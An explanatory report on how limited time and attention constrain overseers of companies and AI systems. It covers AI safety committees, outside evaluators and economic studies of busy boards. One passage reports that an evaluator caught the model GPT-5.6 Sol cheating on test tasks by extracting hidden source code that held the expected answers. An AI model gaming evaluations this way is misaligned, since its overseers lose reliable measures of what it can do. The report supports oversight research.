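# Overseer Attention and the Quality of AI Oversight

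## What overseers do and why time can limit them

An overseer is a person who checks the work of a company, its managers or an AI system and has some power to object to that work or stop it. Overseers include company directors, specialists who test AI models before release, and employees who read AI-written reports before they go to customers. Most have less time than they could usefully spend on the job, and many also hold other jobs. Economists have studied time-pressed company boards for decades, but research on the people who oversee AI is newer and more limited.

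Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described it as a four-person panel with the authority to halt a release that it finds unsafe. In September 2026 the company had a hard case for the committee. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The committee has to judge whether the safeguards around such a model are good enough. Kolter also heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kolter's website lists two further posts, as chief technical advisor at Gray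 Swan AI (a security company that Kolter co-founded) and chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch. These other posts raise the question of how many hours such a judgment takes and whether Kolter has them, though they are not evidence that Kolter does the committee's work badly.

### What a board does

A board of directors is the group with final responsibility for supervising a company's management. In most companies the shareholders elect the board; in a nonprofit the sitting directors often choose new ones. The board approves the largest decisions, and it hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. An outside director (or independent director) is one who does not work for the company and has no business or family ties to it. Outside directors have the least reason to protect the managers, but they also tend to know the company least and usually earn their living elsewhere.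 Boards give detailed work to committees, which are small groups of directors who look into one area, such as the accounts, and then report back or decide on the board's behalf.

Directors do two different jobs, often in the same meeting. They monitor, which means finding out what is going on and acting on it, and they advise, which means helping managers decide well by lending them experience, contacts or technical knowledge. A director who sits on several boards may give better advice because of what they have seen elsewhere, and may need only an hour to give it. Discovering that a division's figures are wrong takes reading and repeated questions, and the managers may not volunteer the answer. Holding many outside posts could therefore leave a director's advice intact, or even improve it, while making their monitoring worse. Much of the dispute about busy boards is over whether any gain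 in advice outweighs the loss in monitoring.

The same distinction applies to AI oversight. OpenAI's committee could at first make recommendations, and in 2024 it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. Outside experts sometimes only advise. When OpenAI prepared its gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for declining others. An adviser has done the job even if the company declines the recommendation, but a monitor who finds a serious danger must also get someone to act on it.

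### Three levels of AI oversight

Boards and trustees sit at the top. Trustees control an organisation on behalf of a stated purpose. Both groups see few individual AI outputs. They mostly see presentations from management, test results, and reports from outside evaluators. They decide whether a release goes ahead and who runs the company, and they can stop an entire product.

Outside evaluators and government institutes work more directly with the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit evaluator METR received access to the final model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). METR also received a technical setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). Evaluators decide their own findings but not whether a model is released, though OpenAI says their results inform its decisions.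 They also do not fully control what the public learns. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that exist only inside the company.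 Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers. NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive than that in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

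A government institute may run similar tests, and state backing can give it time that a private evaluator would struggle to get. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for a chance to assess the model's capabilities. The public release followed on July 9, 2026.

Staff and users check an AI system's outputs and actions one at a time. They accept, correct or reject each one, and can usually stop little else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. The paper calls this real-time oversight, and distinguishes it from the slower work of a designer who watches results over many patients and retrains the system when its accuracy drifts. With AI agents, which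 carry out tasks over many steps, the overseer may be checking a command that the agent is about to run. Companies automate some of this checking with software that monitors AI systems; OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes close monitoring of models in use inside the company. When such software raises an alarm, someone still has to decide whether the alarm is real.

### When attention is the binding constraint

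Oversight requires attention, but an overseer also needs information about what is happening, the expertise to understand it, the authority to act, and an incentive to use that authority. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would improve the outcome and relaxing any other would not.

Suppose an evaluator wants to check 100 test records, each record takes an hour, and the company will show only 60 of them. With 20 hours, the evaluator can check 20 records, and each extra hour allows one more, up to 60. Until then, time is the limit. After that, more time would not help, because the evaluator cannot open the files that contain the other 40 records. And if the evaluator can neither delay the release nor tell anyone who can, even checking all 100 records would not affect the release.

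*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three things that a company can grant an outside evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More days would very probably have helped in a case like that, because longer periods let evaluators design their own tests, debug them and run them again. But more time does not remove every limit. Evaluators commonly get "black-box" access, which means that they can question a model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings, however long they have.

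Transluce's pilot allows six weeks, which is generous compared with the Sonnet evaluation, and OpenAI's decisions about what Transluce can see may limit the work more than time does. But greater access can also take up more of an overseer's attention. If a company gives a small team a large number of transcripts, the team may be limited by the time it has to read them instead of by a lack of information.

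A lack of expertise can also limit overseers. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's measurement of the model's ability then depended heavily on how well it detected cheating and how it scored the cheating it found. More time to read transcripts would help with detection, but it would not have settled how to score runs in which the model cheated, which is a question of method.

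A much-cited list by Sterz and colleagues, used in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), gives four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. The list does not mention time, but time affects two of these requirements, since knowledge takes hours to acquire and long hours wear down self-control. Gaube and colleagues do include available time, as one feature of the organisation around the overseer.

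Outside jobs can also affect overseers' incentives, as well as take up their time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026 while serving as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that, to avoid a conflict of interest, Christiano would step back in the government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the conflict, but it also means that the government's evaluators lose Christiano's expertise on the work where it would be most useful, and they would lose it even if Christiano had more free time.

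### Nominal and effective oversight

Nominal oversight is oversight that exists on paper, whether or not the overseer can carry it out. Effective oversight finds a substantial share of the problems and changes what happens because of them. A committee with a charter and a chair provides nominal oversight from its first day, but it may not become effective. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, raised this question about the safety commitments OpenAI made to state regulators in 2025, telling O'Brien that they could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". Calvin was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

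Faas and colleagues told workshop participants that university exam rules required a human to check an AI system's grading. Each participant then had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer, including the time to consult the sample solution. Many participants tried to check every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. A university that ran its exams this way could truthfully state that a human had checked the grades, despite how little time the checker had for each answer. The workshops were an exercise in interface design, so these figures describe the workload and don't measure how many errors participants missed.

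Gaube and colleagues warn of a related failure, an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Giving overseers more time would not solve this problem.

### Terms from the research on directors

Researchers cannot observe directors' thinking, so they look for signs of good or bad monitoring in a company's financial figures. The market-to-book ratio is the market value of a company's shares divided by its book value. Book value is what the accounts show as belonging to shareholders, so a company with $8 billion of assets and $4 billion of debts has a book value of $4 billion. If investors value all its shares at $10 billion, its market-to-book ratio is 2.5. A higher ratio means that investors expect the managers to make more out of what the company owns, and some researchers treat it as a rough sign of good governance.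 Another measure is return on assets, which is profit divided by assets. If the same company makes a profit of $400 million, its return on assets is 5%.

An abnormal stock return is the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers estimate the expected return from how the share has moved with the market in the past. If a company's share normally moves one for one with the market, but falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers measure this around an announcement, such as a director's resignation, to see whether investors thought the news was good or bad.

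Companies differ in many ways that no database records. Researchers can control for some of these differences with firm fixed effects, a statistical method that gives each company its own baseline. They then compare the company with itself in other years to see whether its results change when its board changes. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as the company's industry or its founder's reputation, but it can't remove the effect of something that changes at the same time as the board. If a company in trouble recruits a famous director with five other seats, its poor results that year may look as if the director caused them.

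One way around that problem is a natural experiment, in which the researcher uses an event outside the subjects' control in place of random assignment. For example, if a crisis at company A suddenly takes up the time of a director who also sits on company B's board, a change at B probably reflects the director's lost attention, provided that the crisis did not affect B in some other way.

### How far directors resemble AI overseers

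Outside directors oversee managers a few times a year, while a person who reviews AI outputs may judge hundreds of items in a day. Directors run short of time because they have competing commitments, so they leave papers unread or miss a meeting. Reviewers run short because a single job gives them so many items to judge, and fatigue and habit matter far more in that work. Findings about directors therefore apply most directly to the boards and trustees of AI companies. Studies of examiners with heavy caseloads are a closer match for staff who check outputs. Outside evaluators, who may spend days or weeks on a single model, fall somewhere between the two groups.

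Market-to-book ratio also differs from safety as a measure of success. It reflects what investors expect to earn, and a board could raise it by approving a profitable release that harms people who own no shares. Evidence that distracted directors cost shareholders money suggests that attention matters to monitoring, but it doesn't show how much attention affects safety.

The fit is only approximate even for the boards of AI companies, because the decisions come faster. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, and announced less than eight weeks later, on September 1, that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Both events could fall between two meetings of a quarterly committee.

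## Models of an overseer with too little time

Suppose that a director has 20 hours a month for two boards, A and B. The first hours on each board are the most useful, because the director spends them on the most worrying papers, and each later hour adds less. After h hours at A, the next hour there is worth 60/h to the director. After h hours at B, the next hour is worth 20/h. That worth can be pay, reputation, interest in the work or protection against a lawsuit. As long as the next hour is worth more at A, the director gains by moving time there from B, and stops when the two values are equal:

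60 / hours at A = 20 / hours at B

The solution is 15 hours at A and 5 at B. The next hour is then worth 4 to the director on either board.

The people whom the director protects may value those hours differently. If the next hour on each board is worth 40/h to them, they would want 10 hours on each. Under the director's split, another hour would be worth 8 to them at B but only about 2.7 at A. This director works every available hour and still leaves B short. More time only partly fixes this, because if the director gives up another job and gains 8 hours a month, 6 of them go to A and 2 to B.

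Directors appear to favour the boards that benefit them most. Masulis and Mobbs (2014), in *Independent director incentives*, found that directors with several seats put more effort into the more prestigious ones. When a board rose in a director's ranking for reasons outside the director's control, the director attended more of its meetings, and the company later performed better. Attendance is a rough measure of effort, since a director can attend without having read the board papers.

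Whole boards make a similar choice when they set an agenda. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) describes "defensive agenda-setting", in which boards add items so that they can later defend themselves to courts and investors. Long-term strategy tends to get less time, because neglecting it causes less immediate trouble.

Monitoring can also leave a board less time to give advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied companies where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These companies had less excess executive pay and less manipulation of earnings, and the chief executive's job depended more on results. They also made worse acquisitions and had lower market values. Such companies may differ from others in ways unrelated to committees, but one would expect this pattern if committee work uses up time for advice.

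### Duties that are hard to measure

An overseer's rewards usually depend on what someone else can observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examine an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore shifts attention towards the basic skills tested and away from curiosity and creative thinking. A company that paid AI reviewers for each case they closed would run the same risk, because following up an odd result takes time and closes no extra cases.

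If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured one. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, up to the point where it stops being pleasant. Someone on a fixed wage is then willing to divide that effort as the employer asks.

An employer can also make other activities less tempting, or ban them. Suppose that an hour of monitoring is worth $100 to a company, and that t hours of outside work earn the overseer 150t − 5t² dollars. The next outside hour then earns 150 − 10t dollars, and the overseer takes outside work until this falls to the reward for another hour of monitoring. If the reward is $20, the overseer does 13 outside hours and earns $1,105, while the company loses monitoring worth $1,300, so a ban would leave the two better off in total. If the reward is $80, the overseer does only 7 outside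 hours, which earn $805 and cost the company $700, so the company should allow them. A ban increases the combined total only when the reward is below $50.

The same outside job can therefore be acceptable for a salesperson on commission and harmful for an overseer on a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure. An overseer's performance is hard to measure because a year with no reported problems may mean that there were none or that the overseer missed them.

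Their argument for restrictions has two limits here. They assume that the employer can ban an activity but cannot ration it, whereas a company can let a director hold a second board seat but not a third. They also assume that outside work benefits only the person who does it, but a director may learn something on a second board that is useful on the first.

### Two firms and one shared director

Ljungqvist and Raff (2017), in *Busy Directors*, built what they describe as the first formal model of busy directors, and they included this transfer of knowledge. In the model, director 1 sits on the boards of firms A and B, and director 2 sits only on B's. They ask what happens at B when A suddenly needs more of director 1's attention.

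Each board has to make a decision, such as how much to invest, and the best choice depends on facts the board does not know. The firm loses the square of the gap between the board's choice and the best one. Without monitoring, its expected loss equals the variance of the best choice, which measures the board's uncertainty. Successful monitoring gives the board several noisy signals that reduce this uncertainty. For example, if the variance starts at 0.2 and the board receives four independent signals, each with an error variance of 0.2, the variance falls to 1/(1/0.2 + 4/0.2) = 0.04. The firm's gain from successful monitoring, written ΔV, is then 0.16.

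Monitoring does not always succeed. Write m1A and m1B for director 1's effort at each firm, and m2B for director 2's effort at B. The chance of success at A is simply m1A. At B it is

p = α1·m1B + α2·m2B

where α1 and α2 are the two directors' abilities. Effort also has a cost to the director, which includes the other things they could have done with the time:

director 1's cost at A = ½·m1A²

director 1's cost at B = ½·m1B² − g·m1B·m2B + τ·m1A·m1B

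director 2's cost at B = ½·m2B² − g·m1B·m2B

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the one before. The term with τ (tau) represents the time conflict between the firms. The harder director 1 works at A, the more burdensome each unit of effort at B becomes.

The number g describes how the colleagues' efforts affect each other. If g is positive, their efforts reinforce each other, so work by one makes work less of a burden for the other. This could happen in a fraud investigation, where one director's questions are more effective if others are also investigating, or on a board where nobody wants to look like the only one shirking. If g is negative, their efforts substitute for each other. Once one director has found a good candidate for chief executive, for example, a second search adds little. The model requires g to lie between −1 and ½.

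Each unit of effort that director 1 puts in at A raises their ability at B, α1, by an amount k, which is zero if nothing learned at A is useful at B. Each director takes into account only a share of B's gain, b1 for director 1 and b2 for director 2, both below 1.

Each director raises their effort at B until one more unit would cost them as much as it brings them:

m1B = b1·ΔV·α1 + g·m2B − τ·m1A

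m2B = b2·ΔV·α2 + g·m1B

Now let director 1's effort at A rise by one unit. In the first equation, α1 rises by k, which adds b1·ΔV·k to director 1's effort at B, and the time conflict subtracts τ. The difference is the net synergy:

S = b1·ΔV·k − τ

Director 1 also responds to whatever director 2 does, and director 2 responds in turn:

change in m1B = S + g × (change in m2B)

change in m2B = g × (change in m1B)

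Putting the second line into the first gives the two spillover results:

change in m1B = S/(1 − g²)

change in m2B = g·S/(1 − g²)

### A worked example

Suppose nothing learned at A is useful at B, and τ is 0.2. Then S = −0.2. The table shows what happens at B for each extra unit of effort at A, with both directors' abilities set to 1 in the last column.

| g | Shared director's effort at B | Colleague's effort at B | Chance of success at B |
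|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (efforts reinforce each other) | −0.238 | −0.095 | −0.333 |
| 0 (no effect on each other) | −0.200 | 0 | −0.200 |
| −0.4 (efforts replace each other) | −0.238 | +0.095 | −0.143 |

These figures are rates per unit of effort at A. Effort at A is a probability in this model, so a realistic increase is a fraction of a unit. If effort at A rises by 0.1, the chance of success at B falls by 3.3 percentage points in the top row and by 1.4 in the bottom row.

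In both the top and bottom rows, the shared director's effort falls by 0.238, made up of a direct loss of 0.2 and a further drop caused by the colleague's response. When efforts reinforce each other, the colleague does less, which discourages the shared director. When they replace each other, the colleague does more, so the shared director feels free to cut back.

In the bottom row, the colleague's extra work makes up for less than half of the loss if the two directors are equally able. The chance of success changes by −0.238·α1 + 0.095·α2, so the colleague has to be at least 2.5 times as able to make up for all of it. But with g at −0.4, a colleague who was 2.5 times as able and cared just as much about B would do so much of the work that the shared director would have had no reason to monitor B. Full compensation is therefore possible only if the shared director is much less able than the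 colleague and also cares more about B, which looks like a special case.

### When a busy director is useful

More plausibly, a busy director can help by applying knowledge gained in one post to another. A director who has studied one chip maker's suppliers already understands much of what could go wrong at another company that buys from them. In AI oversight, Kolter's post at the security company Gray Swan could help in this way if it teaches Kolter about attacks that OpenAI's safeguards have to withstand. A post in an unrelated business would take up time without that benefit.

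In the model, knowledge makes each hour at B more productive and can also make the director want to spend more effort there. How strong the second effect is depends on how much the director cares about B. With k = 1, τ = 0.05 and ΔV = 0.16, if director 1 takes half of B's gain into account, S is 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.03, and extra work at A leads to extra work at B. If director 1 has the same knowledge and time conflict but takes only a fifth of the gain into account, S is 0.032 − 0.05 = −0.018, and effort at B falls. B may still be better off in the second case if what director 1 learned makes the remaining effort productive enough.

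Positive synergy does not guarantee a benefit either. If the directors' efforts replace each other and the colleague is a much better monitor, extra work by the shared director can displace the colleague's more valuable work. Among the combinations they consider, Ljungqvist and Raff find as many in which the busy director helps B as in which the director harms it. This is a count of theoretical possibilities and does not measure how common each one is. In their test on companies that lost stock analyst coverage, colleagues' efforts usually rose and fell together, except in a crisis.

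In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, the two economists suggest that the exception arises because poor monitoring in a crisis probably harms directors so much that the others step in. If so, colleagues compensate when they can see that something is wrong, but an unnoticed safety problem would not prompt them to.

This complicates the usual remedy of limiting how many boards a director may sit on. The share of S&P 500 companies with such limits rose from 27% in 2006 to 74% in 2016. A cap treats a second seat in a related industry the same as one in an unrelated industry, although the related seat may raise S while the unrelated one may only add to the time conflict. But a cap is easier to enforce than a rule based on S, because nobody can look up a director's S.

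### Why each overseer does too little

In this model, even a director with no other job would monitor less than shareholders want, because of free-riding. Directors leave work to each other because they share the benefit, but only the person who does the work has to make the effort. Suppose that each director at B has an ability of 1 and takes half of the firm's gain into account, that g is zero, and that director 1 has no work at A. Each then chooses an effort of 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, compared with 0.16 if they counted the whole gain.

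Reinforcement raises the amount each director supplies to about 0.13 when g is 0.4. Replacement lowers it to about 0.06 when g is −0.4, because each can rely on the other. When overseers' efforts replace each other, adding a second overseer therefore less than doubles the total checking. A committee may have this problem if each member assumes that another has read the technical appendix.

One response is to give each task to a named person. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They prove that an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks should never make both workers responsible for the same task. Measured results depend partly on luck, so a worker paid by results wants compensation for the risk, and tying two people's pay to one result means compensating both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that if one worker is to put in more effort than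 the other, that worker should get the easily measured tasks and the other should get the hard-to-measure ones. A company could apply this by having some staff clear routine alerts and others investigate unusual ones.

The proof assumes that an hour from one worker is a perfect substitute for an hour from the other. In safety work, a second reader is often valuable because they notice different things, and the proof leaves out this benefit. One person can still be responsible for a task while somebody else checks a sample of it.

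### Fatigue, skipped reading and management's summaries

In Ljungqvist and Raff's equations, each extra unit of effort is harder to make than the last but raises the chance of success by the same amount. In practice, a tired person reading late at night probably finds less per hour than they would in the morning. Shapira and colleagues draw on interviews with directors and research into decision-making to argue that overloaded directors take mental shortcuts and question the chief executive less. They also suggest that a director who has worked hard on one subject, such as cybersecurity, may feel that they have done their share and neglect the rest. If they are right, a second duty reduces both the number of hours left for the first and the quality of the work done in them.

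The model also assumes that a director either makes an effort or does not, and it does not account for which papers go unread. Shapira and colleagues cite a practitioner study in which directors of large companies received about 600 pages before a meeting and spent three to four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. That is too fast to read dense material, so directors must be skipping most of it or relying on the summary at the front.

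Management usually writes that summary. In a 2024 survey that the same paper cites, 57% of directors had trouble identifying the key messages in their board papers, and 42% thought managers had not been open enough about bad news. Ljungqvist and Raff assume in their equations that the signals are correct on average and that their errors are independent, but signals that all come from the same management team may be wrong in the same direction.

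In the earlier example, a board with four signals puts 80% of its weight on them and 20% on what it believed before. If all four signals are too optimistic by the same amount d, and the directors do not know this, their expected loss is 0.04 + 0.64d². When d reaches 0.5, the loss is 0.2, the same as with no monitoring. Beyond that point, the directors would do better to ignore the briefing. More time on the same papers would not help them, because they would need a source that management does not control.

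The model also leaves out time in meetings. A colleague who wants to make up for a distracted director can read more at home, but the board still has to discuss what the colleague finds. Shapira and colleagues report that S&P 500 boards met 7.7 times on average in 2024, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, although their responsibilities had grown. One director told them of having perhaps ten issues to raise and choosing three. Shapira and colleagues argue that the board's shared attention is now the binding constraint, more than any one director's time. If so, the colleague's extra 0.095 in the worked example might change very little.

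Finally, the model takes the number of seats as given, but in practice directors choose how many to accept, and companies choose whom to invite. Energetic and able people probably get more offers and can handle more of them. A director with 60 hours a month for four boards gives each board 15 hours, while a director with 24 hours for two boards gives each 12. A researcher who counted seats would call the first director busier, even though that director spends more time on each company.

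## Comparisons of busy and less busy boards

Most researchers measure how busy directors are by counting their board seats, because companies publish which other boards their directors sit on and nobody publishes their hours. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, defined a busy director as an outside director with three or more seats on the boards of listed companies, and a busy board as one on which at least half of the outside directors are busy. This definition has since become common.

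They applied it to 508 large US industrial companies between 1989 and 1995, with 3,366 observations that each covered one company in one year. About 52% of the outside directors were busy but only 21% of the boards were, so roughly a third or more of the outside directors on the other boards must have been busy too. The study therefore mostly compares boards with many busy directors to boards with a fair number.

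### Value, profit and dismissals

Fich and Shivdasani's version of the market-to-book ratio adds a company's debts to the market value of its shares and divides the total by its assets. The company in the earlier example, with $8 billion of assets, $4 billion of debts and shares worth $10 billion, has a ratio of 14/8 = 1.75 by this measure. Using firm fixed effects and controls for size, ownership and other differences, they found that the ratio was 0.042 lower when the board was busy. At the example company, that is $336 million, or about 3.4% of the value of the shares. In their conclusion, they restate the gap as 4.2% of the ratio, which would be right only for a company with a ratio of 1. At the example company, it is 2.4%. They compare the gap with earlier research in which the ratio fell by about 0.04 when a board grew from eight directors to nine.

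Return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower with a busy board. That difference would reduce the example company's profit from $400 million to about $381 million. Fich and Shivdasani say the effect is not particularly large.

Dismissals are a more direct sign of monitoring, since removing a failing chief executive is one of the few things that only a board can do. When profitability fell by 50% relative to the industry, the chance that the board forced out the chief executive rose by 3.52 percentage points if the board was not busy and by 0.59 points if it was. Where outside directors made up at least half of the board, the increases were 6.94 and 1.54 points. A board could be formally independent and still respond to bad results about as weakly as a board dominated by insiders. But these estimates rest on only 58 dismissals. If busy boards dismissed chief executives in proportion to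 their numbers, they made about 12 of the 58 dismissals, and a few different decisions could have changed the result considerably.

### How investors react

On December 28, 2000, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that President-elect George W. Bush would nominate Elaine Chao to his cabinet. Chao sat on six company boards, including those of Clorox and Northwest Airlines, and investors could expect Chao to leave them. Shares in all six companies rose, with an average abnormal return of 3.8% over two days. Fich and Shivdasani caution that investors might have hoped the companies would benefit from Chao's new political influence, or that the nomination might have raised investors' opinion of the remaining directors. They add that Chao was one of the ten busiest directors at large US companies, so the effect of an ordinary busy director leaving would probably be smaller.

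They then looked at 243 voluntary departures. The average abnormal return was 1.33% when a busy director left and 0.90% when a less busy one did. Since prices rose in both cases, busyness can explain at most the extra 0.43 points. The gain was 2.2% in the 18 cases where a busy director's departure left the board no longer busy, and 0.7% in the 27 cases where the board stayed busy. A departure can also make investors expect other reforms, and this test cannot separate that effect from the effect of the director's workload.

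Share price reactions to a director joining another board are harder to attribute to other causes, because nothing else has changed at the companies where the director already sits. In the 106 cases where the new seat brought the director's total to three or more, shares in the existing companies had an average abnormal return of −1.04%. When the director still had fewer than three seats, the average was −0.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 23 cases where the new seat made the existing company's board busy, the average was −1.8%.

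The University at Buffalo (2020) described a later study of directors who resigned from one board and stayed on others. Shares in the companies where they stayed had positive abnormal returns over the next three days. The reaction was stronger at small companies, in risky sectors such as technology, and where the director had specialised expertise. The directors also became more involved and took on more leadership at these companies, and did not look for new seats. This suggests that at least some of the freed time went to the remaining boards.

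### A larger study that found no harm

Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, had reached the opposite conclusion using a much broader sample of 3,190 US companies with at least $100 million in assets. Only about 6% of the directors held three or more seats within the sample, and about half of their seats were at companies on the Forbes 500 lists of the largest US firms. Companies whose directors held more seats in 1995 had slightly higher market-to-book ratios in 1997, but the difference was not statistically significant.

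Ferris and colleagues also looked for signs of shirking. At 200 large companies, outside directors with three or more board seats served on 1.69 committees on average, compared with 1.39 for other outside directors, and their committees held 6.44 meetings a year, compared with 5.40. The meeting figures come from how often the committees met. The paper treats them as attendance, but they do not show whether a director came or had read the meeting papers.

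A further test paired each of 133 companies that shareholders had sued for securities fraud with a company in the same industry that had not been sued. Directors held an average of 1.77 board seats at the sued companies and 1.75 at the others. When Ferris and colleagues controlled for other differences, companies whose outside directors held more seats were more likely to have been sued, but the link was only weakly significant.

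Investors reacted well when a company with no busy directors appointed its first, with an average abnormal return of 2.12% across 41 cases. The average was 0.41% for a wider group of 84 appointments that increased the number of busy directors. Fich and Shivdasani subtracted the first group from the second and inferred a return of −1.22% for the 43 companies that already had a busy director. This would mean that investors welcome a company's first busy director but react badly to a second. However, the calculation assumes that the 84 appointments include the 41. The table in the 2003 paper suggests that they do, but the text describes the 84 as companies that already had busy directors.

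### Averages, shares and company size

Fich and Shivdasani argued that the 2003 study had missed the harm partly because it measured busyness by the average number of seats. One director with many seats can raise the average of a board whose other members have plenty of time. They gave four examples from 1993:

| Company | Seats held by each outside director | Average | Share with three or more | Busy board? |
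|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host Marriott | 4, 8, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Gannett | 1, 2, 3, 9, 2 | 3.4 | 40% | No |
| Clorox | 1, 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2.7 | 50% | Yes |
| MGM Grand | 8, 1, 2 | 3.7 | 33% | No |

Host Marriott and Gannett have nearly the same average number of seats per director, but only Host Marriott's board counts as busy. Clorox has the lowest average of the four and a busy board, while MGM Grand has the highest average and a board that is not busy. When Fich and Shivdasani replaced their busy-board measure with average seats, they no longer found a statistically significant effect on firm value. The estimate was still negative, so the result shows that the average is a noisy measure, not that holding more seats is harmless.

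The choice of measure cannot explain the whole dispute. Ferris and colleagues also calculated the share of directors with three or more seats, and reported that it gave similar results to the average. Their share covered all directors, including executives, so it differed slightly from Fich and Shivdasani's measure.

Cashman, Gillan and Jun (2012), in *Going Overboard?*, tried to reconcile the two studies with 11,494 firm-years of newer data, from 1999 to 2008. They ran the same tests on large US firms in the S&P 500 and on smaller firms, with and without firm fixed effects. The table shows how much the market-to-book ratio (which they call Tobin's Q) changes with a busy board, or with one more seat per independent director.

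| Companies | Busy board, no fixed effects | One more seat, no fixed effects | Busy board, fixed effects | One more seat, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.130 | −0.091 | −0.085 | −0.083 |
| Smaller companies | +0.174 | +0.152 | −0.102 | −0.109 |
| All | +0.160 | +0.180 | −0.019 | −0.054 |

In every row, the results for the average and the busy-board measure have the same sign. That sign depends on the size of the companies and on whether the test compares different companies or the same company at different times. A likely reason is that promising small companies attract sought-after directors, so they have both high values and busy boards. When the board of one such company becomes busier, though, the company's value tends to fall.

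With fixed effects, a busy board lowers the average ratio by 3.8% in the S&P 500 and by 5.3% among smaller companies. This supports Fich and Shivdasani, but not strongly, because both estimates are only weakly significant and the estimate for all companies together is indistinguishable from zero. Cashman and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ too much to combine. They also found some evidence that the link weakened after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on corporate governance. Earlier research had found that busy directors missed more board meetings, and that this also became less common after the Act.

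### Young companies and companies outside the US

Busy directors seem to be most useful to companies that need advice. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are busy boards detrimental?*, studied companies that had just gone public. Busy boards were common among them and added to their value. Field and colleagues accept that busy directors may be worse monitors, but argue that their experience and contacts make them excellent advisers to managers who have never run a listed company. The benefit extended to all but the most established companies. It was smallest among the Forbes 500, from which Fich and Shivdasani drew their whole sample. Field and colleagues suggest that these companies probably need monitoring more than advice.

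These findings may not conflict with the negative fixed-effects results for smaller companies, because small companies are not necessarily young. Half of the smaller companies that Cashman and colleagues studied had been in the main US database of share prices for at least 13 years.

A company's age matters outside the United States too. *Better directors or distracted directors?* (Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao, 2018) examined non-US companies from 1999 to 2012 and found that those with busy boards had lower market-to-book ratios and lower profits, except at younger companies, where the effect on value reversed. The direction of the main result is easier to believe than its size. The paper reports that the ratio falls by 0.05 for each one percent increase in busy independent directors. If that means one percentage point, a ten-point increase would cut the ratio by 0.5, about twelve times what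 Fich and Shivdasani found for a busy board.

About 70% of the companies in the non-US sample had busy boards. The single-country studies that Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao review have conflicting results. Busy directors were associated with higher company value in Italy and better performance in Colombia, but with worse performance in Germany. In Australia, companies with busy directors paid their chief executives more and tied pay and dismissal less closely to results. Two studies of India, both published in 2009, had opposite findings about independent directors with several board seats.

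### What the three-seat definition misses

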